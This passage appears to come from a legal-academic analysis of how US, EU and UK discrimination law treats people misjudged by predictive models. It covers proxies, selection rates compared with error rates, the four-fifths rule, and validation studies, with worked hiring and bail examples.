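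A claimant with a protected ground faces a related problem if the decision-maker relied on some other reason and was mistaken about it. American courts apply the honest belief rule. In a typical disparate treatment case, the employer gives a reason for its decision, and the employee tries to show that it is a pretext for discrimination. Proving the reason mistaken is not enough, because the court asks whether the employer sincerely believed it. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), a company had dismissed a secretary for disability fraud after investigators filmed her walking and shopping following knee surgery. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the company without deciding whether she had committed fraud.

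The appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee has a stricter version, set out in *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), which requires the employer to have reasonably relied on specific facts it had at the time. An employer that rejects a candidate because it trusts a vendor's predictive score probably has an honest belief, however bad the score is. But it might find it harder to point to specific facts about the candidate if the vendor gave it only a number.

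UK law reaches a similar result by comparing how the employer treated the worker with how it would have treated someone else. In *Strathclyde Regional Council v Zafar; Zafar v Glasgow City Council*, decided in 1997 and reported in 1998, a council had dismissed a worker over complaints of sexual harassment that turned out to be unsupported. The dismissal was unfair under employment law, and a tribunal presumed that it was also racial discrimination because the council had no other adequate explanation. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed. Unreasonable treatment doesn't show that the employer would have treated a person of another race any better, since it may treat everyone badly. Lord Morison had explained in the court below, in *Glasgow City Council v Zafar*, that the right comparison is with how the same employer treats others, not with how a reasonable employer would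 have behaved.

This logic makes it hard for a person whom a model has misjudged to claim direct discrimination. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has moved house three times in two years, and this rule does not help predict who will repay. A Black applicant whom it wrongly refuses can show that the lender acted foolishly. But the lender would also have refused a white applicant with three moves, so the refusal is not direct discrimination.

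Tribunals still apply *Zafar*. The claimant in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v I Sodola (Debarred)* (2026) was a Black call handler who had applied for promotion for the fourth time. He scored 7 out of 15 at interview, while the four successful candidates, all white, scored between 9 and 14. He then waited almost three months for written feedback, which told him nothing new. An employment tribunal found that race did not explain the rejection but did explain the delay. The appeal tribunal overturned the finding on the delay, because poor practice alone could not logically support an inference about race. An employer's explanation does not have to be sensible, as long as it has nothing to do with race. (The claimant took no part in the appeal, so the appeal tribunal heard only the employer's side.)

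An employer's bad explanation can still be useful evidence. The appeal tribunal quoted earlier decisions under which a lie, or several inconsistent explanations that a tribunal disbelieves, can help shift the burden of proof to the employer. So an employer that made an honest mistake is in a better position than one that made up a reason afterwards.

### When a proxy counts as the ground itself

Direct discrimination by computer is clearest when someone has put the protected trait into the program. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a British medical school that did this in the 1980s. An employee wrote a program to imitate the school's past admissions decisions, so he gave women and non-white applicants negative points. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

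Few developers would do that today, but a model can use a proxy, another fact closely associated with the protected trait. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine that 90% of a group like Alice's, defined by car, postcode and year of birth, have dark skin. If a company uses these facts to reject the group because it doesn't want dark-skinned customers, the reason for the rejection is skin colour, so the case is easy in principle, though hard to prove. In *CHEZ*, the case about the electricity meters, the Court of Justice similarly said that putting a district's meters out of reach would be direct discrimination if the company did it because most residents were Roma, even though some, like Ms Nikolova, were not.

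If the company has no such motive, much depends on how closely the proxy matches the protected ground. The leading UK case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of state pension age swim for free, and that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam for free and he paid 75 pence. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because pension age depended on sex, and Mr James would have swum for free if he had been a woman.

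Pregnancy matches sex less closely, since only women are pregnant but most women at any given time are not. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), which the Los Angeles department relied on, the US Supreme Court had held that a disability plan that excluded pregnancy did not discriminate by sex, because the people who were not pregnant included both men and women. Congress reversed that rule in 1978. The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view from the start and held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination. For direct discrimination, it is apparently enough that everyone the rule disadvantages is a woman.

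A looser connection to a protected characteristic is not enough. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery in Northern Ireland refused to make a cake with the message "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court held that this was not direct discrimination by sexual orientation, because people of any orientation can support gay marriage. Under this test, a group that is 90% dark-skinned would probably not qualify, and the customers would have to claim indirect discrimination instead.

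Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers give up on direct discrimination too early when a machine makes the decision. Direct discrimination requires no intent, as *James* shows, so a model that relies on an exact proxy can discriminate directly even if its developers never thought about sex or race. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, a well-known example, marked down graduates of two women's colleges. A model can also combine many features, none a close proxy for sex on its own, to separate men from women almost perfectly. Adams-Prassl and colleagues add that a model may carry on the discrimination of the people whose decisions it learned from, as the medical school's program did.

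The argument is convincing for the women's colleges. It is harder to apply to combined features, because a court would have to decide whether 99%, 95% or 90% is close enough to count as "almost perfectly", and the cases on exact matches give little guidance. In *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, Xenidis (2021) sees a more basic mismatch, because EU law requires a causal link between a protected ground and the treatment, while machine learning works with correlations.

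She also points out that algorithms sort people by several traits at once, but EU law has no clear rule against discrimination that arises only from a combination of grounds. In one test, commercial face analysis software got the gender of dark-skinned women wrong between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time, much more often than for women or dark-skinned people in general. A claimant who has to choose between sex and ethnicity can describe only part of that problem.

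Decision-makers may in principle still use facts that merely correlate with a protected ground. The Commission's guidelines after *Test-Achats* allow car insurers to charge more for powerful engines, even though more men than women drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. The guidelines do not allow insurers to base prices on the driver's height or weight, which presumably predict risk mainly because tall, heavy drivers are more often men.

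### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *On the Ground of Her Sex(uality)* (1998) that people have no general duty to be rational, so they do not wrong anybody merely by behaving irrationally. For example, a landlord who refuses tenants born on a Tuesday has no good reason to do so, but that alone does not violate the tenants' rights. On this view, if the proxy argument fails, a misjudged person cannot claim that the decision should be unlawful just because it was senseless. Discrimination law would then forbid decisions based on race or sex because of what is wrong with those particular reasons, not because they are bad predictors.

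There are exceptions. Courts in all three legal systems can review irrational decisions by public authorities, and employees in the UK can complain of unfair dismissal. But a private lender usually has no comparable duty to a stranger it turns down.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman largely accept Gardner's point about single decisions. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they argue that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same arbitrary rule shuts the same people out of many opportunities. Suppose that each of three lenders wrongly refuses one in ten reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, only one reliable borrower in 1,000 is refused by all three. If they all buy the same model, 100 in 1,000 are, even though each lender is as accurate as before. The rejections in the study of hiring games also overlapped, though much less completely.

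Their solution is to break up the pattern, for example by adding some randomness to the decisions, so that the same people don't lose every time. This would help the 100 borrowers, but it wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes, because each lender would still refuse one reliable borrower in ten. It is also unclear how much of the complaint is about arbitrariness. A person whom every lender refuses is just as badly off if the shared rule is sensible but wrong about her.

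That limits how much the argument helps the residents of the late-paying postcode, because the rule against them is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense. It is right about 80% of the people it applies to, and a firm with ordinary costs has a reason to use it. A ban on irrational decisions would cover the landlord and the worthless rule about moving house. It might also cover the Dutch insurers that charged more for house numbers with a letter in them, unless the letter predicted accidents. It would not cover most of the mistakes that an accurate model makes.

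### Adding more grounds

Lawmakers could instead widen the list of protected grounds. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) proposes protecting groups that algorithms create. Some of these are easy to understand, such as dog owners, video gamers or sad teenagers. Others are defined by things like mouse movements or the pixels in a photograph, and no human could say what their members have in common. Wachter focuses on groups that don't overlap with a protected group, because existing law can deal with those that do.

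She first tests whether these groups fit the usual reasons for protecting a trait: that people can't change it, that it is irrelevant to merit, that people who have it have a history of oppression, or that it matters socially. They mostly don't. People who move their mouse in a certain way have no history of oppression and don't know that they are a group. Decision-makers don't look down on them either, and many theories regard looking down on people as the core of discrimination.

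Wachter answers that such a trait can be unchangeable in practice. People can't work towards a goal if they don't know what counts, if it changes from month to month, or if a computer measures it without their knowledge. A student hoping to go to university can study for good grades, but an applicant who is refused a loan because of her web traffic can't do anything comparable. Wachter calls this artificial immutability, and she wants the law to give more weight to whether people control the criteria by which others judge them.

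The proposal describes a real harm, but it is a different harm from being misjudged. A borrower who would have defaulted has no more control over a secret criterion than one who would have repaid, so the theory would protect both. It might not protect the punctual residents if the firm published its postcode rule and kept it stable, because they could then understand the rule and, at some expense, move. Wachter also thinks that AI makes it practically impossible to meet her conditions for good criteria, which include stability and transparency. If she is right, almost every decision based on machine learning would be suspect, and a court would need a further test to identify the acceptable ones.

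Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius classify non-discrimination laws by how they list protected grounds. In a closed system, such as the EU's non-discrimination directives, the law names every protected ground and courts can't add others. An open system requires equal treatment without naming any grounds. Hybrid systems combine the two, typically by adding an open phrase to a list of grounds. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race and over a dozen others, and the European Convention on Human Rights includes "other status" in its list.

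A closed list of protected grounds can leave people just outside it unprotected. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder claimed that his employer had dismissed him for being obese. The Court of Justice held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination based on obesity, although obesity can count as a disability if it hinders a person's work for a long time. Wachter notes that the Court has long refused to add new grounds. Xenidis looks to Article 21 of the Charter for a way to deal with new kinds of groups. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so a customer could not simply invoke the article's open-ended wording against a lender.

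The main advantage of a closed list is legal certainty. A lender can check its model against a handful of known grounds and then rely on the result. Under an open list, it might have to defend any distinction its model makes, and a model with several hundred inputs makes many. Shops would also be unsure whether student discounts and free delivery for large orders were lawful. But a closed list is easier to avoid. A firm that may not use ethnicity can look for a closely related trait that the law doesn't mention, and with enough data it will often find one. An open list removes that incentive because the firm would have to justify using the replacement too.

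Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by allowing any reasonable justification for grounds that are not on the list. The European Court of Human Rights similarly demands very weighty reasons for distinctions by race or sex and accepts weaker ones for many other distinctions. Under such a system, Alice could at least make the electricity company explain why a 5% risk justifies a deposit ten times as high as her neighbours', which it might struggle to do. The firm that refuses everyone in the late-paying postcode would find its policy easier to justify, because it would only need to defend the rule, not its refusal of each punctual resident.

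## The disparity stage: why courts compare selection rates and not mistakes

A person who cannot show that a protected ground was the reason for a decision can still claim indirect discrimination if the practice behind it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. American courts usually look for that disadvantage by comparing selection rates. At the lender with the 100 applicants, the rates were 60% for minority applicants and 80% for majority applicants.

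### What an American claimant has to show

Title VII requires the claimant to identify a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court held that they also had to show which practice caused the disparity. Congress overrode another part of that ruling in 1991 but kept this requirement, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). An applicant rejected by a screening model can meet this requirement more easily than one who went through a series of interviews, because the model is a single practice that she can name.

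The best-known measure of the gap is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 60 / 80, or 75%, which is below the 80% threshold.

Software developers often mistake the four-fifths rule for the law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, calls it the "dominant legal test" in the United States. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that it was never a legal test. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and they said expressly that it did not apply to individual complaints. The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that it was no more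 than a rule of thumb for the courts either. A claimant can win even if the ratio of selection rates is above 80%, and can lose if it is below.

One reason is that the ratio does not depend on how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply. One has 100 applicants of each sex, and the other has ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the same rule would have pointed to discrimination against men.

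Courts therefore use standard statistical tests to assess whether the gap could have arisen by chance. For the lender's figures, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 6% that chance alone would produce a gap this large. The simpler test that Bommasani and colleagues applied to the hiring games gives just under 5%. Courts have used cutoffs of 10%, 5% and 1%, so the claim against this lender might depend on which test and cutoff the judge prefers. With 1,000 applicants and the same percentages, both tests would put the probability far below 1%.

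With very large numbers of applicants, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If an employer selects 61% of 50,000 men and 60% of 50,000 women, chance is an unlikely explanation, but few people would call the difference serious. Some courts therefore also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. Testing many jobs at once also makes some gaps look significant by luck. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, which reduced the share of positions with a significant shortfall for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, their main result.

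The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to go further and require claimants to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. An employer whose test reflects unequal schooling could then argue that the schools caused the gap. The workers in *Griggs* might have struggled to meet a strict version of this requirement, since the difference in diplomas arose before they applied to Duke Power. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Office's opinion leaves state-law claims in place. Even if the EEOC withdraws the old guidelines, private claimants can still use significance tests, which courts adopted without relying on the four-fifths rule.

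### "Particular disadvantage" in the EU and the UK

European claimants can use statistics but don't always need them. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) found no fixed threshold in the case law for a "particular disadvantage". In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits in Greece disadvantaged women, because far more women than men are shorter than that.

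In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice compared the percentages of men and women who qualified to claim compensation for unfair dismissal. British workers needed two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court said that this did not appear to be a considerably smaller percentage of women. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, which would also have passed the four-fifths rule. But women were 38% more likely than men to be excluded. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large enough because it had persisted for years, though they accepted the government's justification.

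Weerts and colleagues infer from later cases that the size of a gap may matter less than its connection to existing inequality. In a 2020 case about cuts to large Austrian pensions, the Advocate General was unimpressed by the argument that the cuts mostly affected older men. Her reason was that men had the largest pensions because they had earned more and held more senior posts. On this reasoning, a gap that deepens an existing disadvantage counts for more than an equally large gap that affects a privileged group.

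UK law uses the same phrase, "particular disadvantage", and the leading case is *Essop v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. This helps people rejected by a machine-learning model, since even its developers may not know why one group does worse. The Office of Legal Counsel wants nearly the opposite rule for American claimants.

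### Equal selection rates, unequal mistakes

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to an employer. Forty in each group are qualified, and the employer hires 40 from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, qualified | 36 | 24 |
| Hired, unqualified | 4 | 16 |
| Rejected, qualified | 4 | 16 |
| Rejected, unqualified | 56 | 44 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 10% | 40% |

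A qualified member of Group B is four times as likely to be rejected as a qualified member of Group A. Chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in 100. But the selection rates are identical, so an American court that compares them will find no disparity, and the employer will never have to justify its test. Wrongly rejecting 16 applicants from Group B doesn't lower the group's selection rate, because the employer hired 16 unqualified members of the same group instead.

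This can happen without any prejudice. Suppose the test has only two results, high or low. In Group A, 90% of people with a high result are qualified, compared with 7% of those with a low result. In Group B, the figures are 60% and 27%. The employer hires everyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It reads the results correctly and applies the same cutoff to everyone, but the test is worse at distinguishing qualified candidates from unqualified ones in Group B, perhaps because its makers tried it mainly on members of Group A.

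Selection rates can also be equal because an employer promotes nobody. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better than others. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) uses the case to show that equal rates may mean little, because the selection rate was zero for every group once the city dropped the exam. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion.

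Courts still have good reasons to compare selection rates. Employers have them on file, and Raghavan and Kim note that a court reviewing past decisions often lacks the information needed for more sophisticated measures. Raghavan and Kim would rather have developers and auditors apply those measures during model development, when they have records of how some people performed.

Error rates also depend on someone's judgement of who is qualified. If supervisors underrate good workers from one group, a model that perfectly predicts their ratings will seem to make no mistakes. The hospital model had a similar problem because it predicted costs instead of illness. If selection rates were unequal, a court would at least have reason to suspect a problem.

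### Could *Teal* help?

The Supreme Court has held that an employer can't excuse a test with unequal pass rates by pointing to its overall promotion rates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for promotion to welfare supervisor to pass a written exam. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of white candidates. The state then favoured Black candidates among those who had passed, and promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. It argued that this "bottom line" disproved any disparate impact.

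Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued, and the Court rejected the state's defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so an employer can't justify shutting people out with an unequal exam by pointing to others of the same race who were promoted. Justice Powell replied in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, and that claimants who use group figures to prove their case can't object when the employer uses them in its defence.

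Brennan's reasoning seems to suit the 16 qualified members of Group B well. The employer's only answer to them is that it hired 16 unqualified members of their group. But the employees in *Teal* could point to a step where the pass rates differed, whereas this employer used one test, and equal shares of both groups passed it.

*Teal* would help if the model contained a separate step that screened out more of one group. Suppose it first rejects anyone with a year's gap in their CV, which removes 10 of the 100 applicants in Group A and 30 of the 100 in Group B, and then scores the rest so that 40 from each group succeed. The pass rates at the first step are 90% and 70%, a ratio of 78%, and the members of Group B who failed there could challenge the gap rule on its own. But many machine-learning models combine hundreds of inputs into one score, with no separate steps. Under the 1991 amendments,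 a court may treat a decision-making process as a single practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis.

A claimant could try to change the pool of people being compared. Courts sometimes leave out people who lack the qualifications for a job before they compare the groups. Among qualified applicants, the employer hired 90% of Group A and 60% of Group B, so Group B's selection rate was 67% of Group A's. In this pool, a gap in false negative rates is also a gap in selection rates. But courts usually mean qualifications that can be checked in advance, such as a nursing licence. Here "qualified" means that someone would have done the job well, and nobody knows that about the people the employer rejected.

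### Proposals to count errors instead

Some scholars think that error rates deserve a place in the analysis. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starts by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. Her example is a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after the family found a bat in the house. The doctor thought infection was very unlikely, but a missed case would have been fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. People can use a calibrated score to decide what to believe, but what they should do about it depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

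If jurors convicted white defendants only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants when guilt was more likely than not, we would call that discrimination. Hellman argues that we can express the standard a jury applies as a balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In the COMPAS data, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks as if the courts were using a harsher standard for Black people.

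She then admits that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court would let almost all of them go, and the balance of mistakes would be quite different from that for well-founded arrests. An unequal ratio is therefore only a reason to look more closely. The data may be wrong, as when arrests stand in for crimes, or it may be right but reflect an earlier injustice. For example, if a model predicts reoffending from poor education, and Black defendants went to worse schools, the model turns that disadvantage into a higher predicted risk.

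The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull go further and offer a direct measure of disparate impact, which they developed for bail decisions. As Grossman and colleagues present it, the measure is

Δ = (T₁ − T₂) × (1 − μ) + (F₁ − F₂) × μ

T is the release rate among a group's defendants who would comply with their bail conditions, and F is the release rate among those who would violate them. The subscripts stand for the two groups, and μ is the share of all defendants who would violate their conditions. Δ is the average gap in release rates between defendants from different groups who would behave the same way. If it is positive, judges are more lenient towards Group 1.

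### The bail example

Grossman and colleagues reject error rates because of the problem of inframarginality. A threshold determines what happens to people just above or below it, but an error rate also depends on how many people in the group are far from it. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even when a judge holds them to the same standard.

In a hypothetical example, a judge decides whether to release or detain 200 defendants, 100 in each of two groups. If released, low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of violating their bail conditions and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. The judge knows each defendant's risk category, releases everyone who is low-risk and detains everyone who is high-risk. The groups differ only in that 30 members of Group 1 and 40 members of Group 2 are high-risk.

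| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, would comply | 63 | 54 |
| Released, would violate | 7 | 6 |
| Detained, would comply | 18 | 24 |
| Detained, would violate | 12 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 18 / 81 = 22% | 24 / 78 = 31% |

A harmless member of Group 2 is more likely to be detained than a harmless member of Group 1, even though the judge applied the same rule to everyone. Δ is about 0.09, which wrongly suggests discrimination against Group 2. To lower that group's false positive rate to 22%, the judge would have to release about 11 of its 40 high-risk members while still detaining every equally risky member of Group 1.

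Long makes the same point with a teacher who grades two sections of a class. In the first section, 20 students deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In the second, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. Suppose the teacher gives ten Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and one in five of the Bs in each section is a mistake. Then two of the 20 students who deserve an A in the first section get a B (10%), compared with four of the ten in the second (40%). Long thinks that a wronged student in the second section can complain about the wrong grade, but not that the teacher was unfair to the section, because a B is as likely to be right there as in the first section.

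These are the same two percentages as in the hiring example, but the sections of Long's class differ in how many students deserve an A, and a bad grade is equally reliable in both. In the hiring example, the two groups contain equal numbers of qualified people, but 27% of rejections in Group B are mistakes, compared with 7% in the other group.

Even when base rates are equal, unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, as Brian Hedden shows in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his example, each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. Suppose the first room has 12 coins with a 75% chance and eight with a 12.5% chance, and the second has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. Each room can expect ten heads. A forecaster who predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50% can expect to miss one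 of the ten in the first room and four of the ten in the second, again 10% and 40%. Nobody has treated the people in the second room unfairly, because the labels already contain everything there is to know about the coins.

Aziz Huq, a law professor, has a different objection, which Hellman describes. Huq would judge a criminal justice algorithm by whether it does racial minorities more good than harm overall, counting people it never scores, such as potential victims of crime. This makes sense for policing, which affects whole neighbourhoods, but it is less suitable for hiring. Under this test, the 16 unqualified members of Group B who got jobs might offset the 16 qualified members who didn't, and the majority in *Teal* refused to accept that kind of offsetting.

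### Where the objection is strong and where it is weak

The two proposals give surprising results when applied to both examples.

| | Hiring: Group A / Group B | Bail: Group 1 / Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired or released | 40% / 40% | 70% / 60% |
| Deserving people refused | 10% / 40% | 22% / 31% |
| Hellman's ratio | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 1.13 |
| Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's Δ | 0 | 0.09 |

Hellman's ratio and Δ both show a disparity in the bail example, where the judge did nothing wrong, and neither shows one in the hiring example. Hellman's ratio is equal for the two groups of applicants because the less reliable test raises both of Group B's error rates fourfold. Δ is zero because it equals the gap in selection rates when two groups have the same base rate, and here that gap is zero. A court would have to compare the false negative rates directly to discover what happened to Group B.

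Hellman might accept this result. She discusses an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, and she doubts that it is unfair to men if the mistakes help some and hurt others. A well-prepared man loses the chance to stand out, but she sees his complaint as being that the professor should have used a better exam, and she doubts that people have a right to the best one available. That fairly describes one man's complaint, but it is less convincing when an employer can see that its test works well for one ethnic group and badly for another and keeps using it.

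Grossman and colleagues' objection is strong in the bail example because the two groups differ in risk, so the judge can reduce the gap only by treating equally risky people differently. The same is true of a lender to the extent that differences in default rates between groups of applicants explain the gap in its error rates. If courts defined discrimination as a difference in error rates, they would condemn such a lender for relying on accurate information.

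The objection is much weaker against the hiring test. The two groups of applicants are equally good, so the difference in their score distributions comes from the test. Grossman and colleagues could correctly point out that the employer applied the same 50% cutoff to everyone and that the error rates differ only because of those distributions, but the employer could use a better test. Suppose it switches to a trial day that identifies 36 of the 40 qualified people in each group. Group B's false negative rate falls from 40% to 10%, the employer hires 12 fewer unqualified people, and nobody has to meet a higher or lower standard than before. Hedden's forecaster cannot make a similar change because no better label exists.

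Long considers calibration necessary but not sufficient for fairness, and he also accepts that people may object to a procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than it needs to. But American law gives them no way to raise this objection, because a less discriminatory alternative has to reduce the disparate impact. Both groups already have a selection rate of 40%, so there is no disparate impact for the trial day to reduce.

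In real systems, both explanations usually apply. Minority mortgage applicants in the United States have a higher default rate, and their credit scores are also less accurate. A court can't tell from a difference in error rates how much each contributes. It would also have to look at how well the scores separate applicants who would repay from those who would default in each group, as Blattner and Nelson did, and ask whether better information was available at a reasonable price.

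The bail example is a weaker objection to Hellman's more modest proposal, that unequal errors should prompt further investigation, because selection rates have the same weakness. The judge released 70% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2, and that gap also arose only because the groups differed in risk. Courts tolerate this weakness because the comparison is only the first step in a case, and the defendant can then explain the gap. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that disparate impact law can treat a decision as discriminatory even when the prediction behind it is true, so it is normal for the law to impose some burden on the decision-maker.

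Grossman and colleagues reply that error rates would confuse people. They argue that most lawyers understand that a 10% difference in detention rates may have an innocent explanation, but few would realise that the same is true of a 10% difference in error rates. They add that selection rates are well established in the case law, and they see no benefit that would justify a change. The worry about confusion is reasonable, though judges already hear evidence about significance tests that most of them could not calculate. The claim that there is no benefit is weaker, because false negative rates in the hiring example reveal a large problem that selection rates do not show.

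Some researchers prefer to compare people of similar risk. They first estimate everyone's risk from all the available facts, then check whether decisions about people of similar risk still differ by race. They applied this method to about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022, in which officers chose to search 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. In several large police forces, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying something illegal. This comparison is better evidence of unequal treatment than a raw gap in search rates, although the risk model could be trained only on people whom officers had searched.

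However, the method would not help Group B if the analyst had only the employer's test results. The employer hired everyone with a chance above 50% and no others, whatever their group, so the adjusted gap would be zero. The analyst would need better information about the applicants than the employer had.

### Error rates in EU law

European courts may have more freedom to consider mistakes, because a "particular disadvantage" does not have to be a difference in selection rates. Weerts and colleagues discuss face recognition that fails more often for people with dark skin. They think the unequal failures could count as indirect discrimination if a shop or a landlord uses the system to control entry, because the failures would keep people from goods and services. They also suggest that the law might cover products that work less well for one group, though they found little case law on this.

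This reasoning could help the 16 qualified members of Group B. They could argue that the employer's test puts qualified people from their group at a disadvantage compared with equally qualified people from Group A, and no rule requires them to start with the totals. But the Court of Justice has not held that such a comparison is enough, and after *Seymour-Smith* it is hard to predict how large the difference would have to be.

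Weerts and colleagues conclude that no single measure or threshold can prove that a system complies with EU law. Each measure rests on a view about which differences between groups are acceptable. People who demand equal selection rates assume that recorded differences in merit or risk should not affect who gets the benefit, while those who demand equal error rates accept those differences, including any caused by past discrimination, as a valid reason for unequal outcomes. A court has to decide which view suits the case, so the value a fairness measure should have usually depends on the case.

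One Dutch case shows that evidence of unequal errors can at least shift the burden of proof. In 2022 a student complained that the face check in her university's exam software often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. In an interim ruling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed indirect discrimination based on her experience and on research showing that face recognition works less well for some groups. She did not have to produce the software's error rates at her university. The university then had to show that it had not discriminated, and in 2023 the institute accepted its evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour.

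## The justification stage: how accuracy on average becomes a defence

After a claimant proves a disparity, the defendant can still win by showing that it had a good enough reason for the practice. For a predictive model, the reason is usually that people with good scores do better on average than people with bad ones. This can be true even if the model misjudged the claimant and many others, so the defence can succeed despite those errors.

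SEPTA, a Pennsylvania transport authority, wanted fit transit police, so it required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of the women passed, compared with almost 60% of the men. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a cutoff must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question". SEPTA then relied on a study of how well people performed physical police tasks. Between 70% and 90% of those who passed the run met the standards for these tasks, while only 5% to 20% of those who failed it did. In 2002 the court accepted that SEPTA had proved business necessity.

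The study also showed that some of the people who failed the run could have done the job. Suppose that 80% of those who pass and 12.5% of those who fail are capable, whatever their sex. Of every 100 women, about ten are capable and pass, and 11 are capable and fail. Of every 100 men, the figures are 48 and five. SEPTA would then turn away 53% of the capable women and 9% of the capable men, although men and women who pass are equally likely to be capable. The court did not have to compare such percentages. It pointed out that women could generally pass after moderate training, which is a fair answer when the test is a run, but a loan applicant cannot train to improve a score based on her postcode.

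### What a validation study measures

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity". Employers usually prove both with a validation study. Since 1978, the standard instructions for these studies have been the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also contain the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel lists the three kinds of evidence that count under the Guidelines. Content validity means the test resembles the job, as when a typist takes a typing test. Construct validity means the test measures a trait that matters for the job. Criterion-related validity means scores predict how well people work. This is the natural choice for a machine-learning model, because its inputs may look nothing like the job.

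In a criterion-related study, an employer collects its workers' test scores and a measure of their performance, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. It calculates the correlation between the two, which is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they rank everyone perfectly. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they generally treat a test as related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation has to be about 0.3 to reach that level with 44 workers, but 0.1 is enough with 400.

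The best selection methods are not far above 0.3. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, put the average correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.31 for tests of general ability. To see what such figures mean for individuals, suppose that 50 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and that the employer hires the 50 with the highest scores. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the results are roughly these:

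| Correlation | Able and hired | Able and rejected | Able applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 27 | 23 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 17 | 33% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the employer gets 97 more good workers per 1,000 hires than it would from a lottery. That is worth a lot of money and is a sensible reason to use the test. But the test rejects 40% of the able applicants.

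The study will not identify those 40%, because employers normally validate a test on people they already employ. Statisticians can adjust the correlation for the missing low scorers, but cannot tell which of them would have done well.

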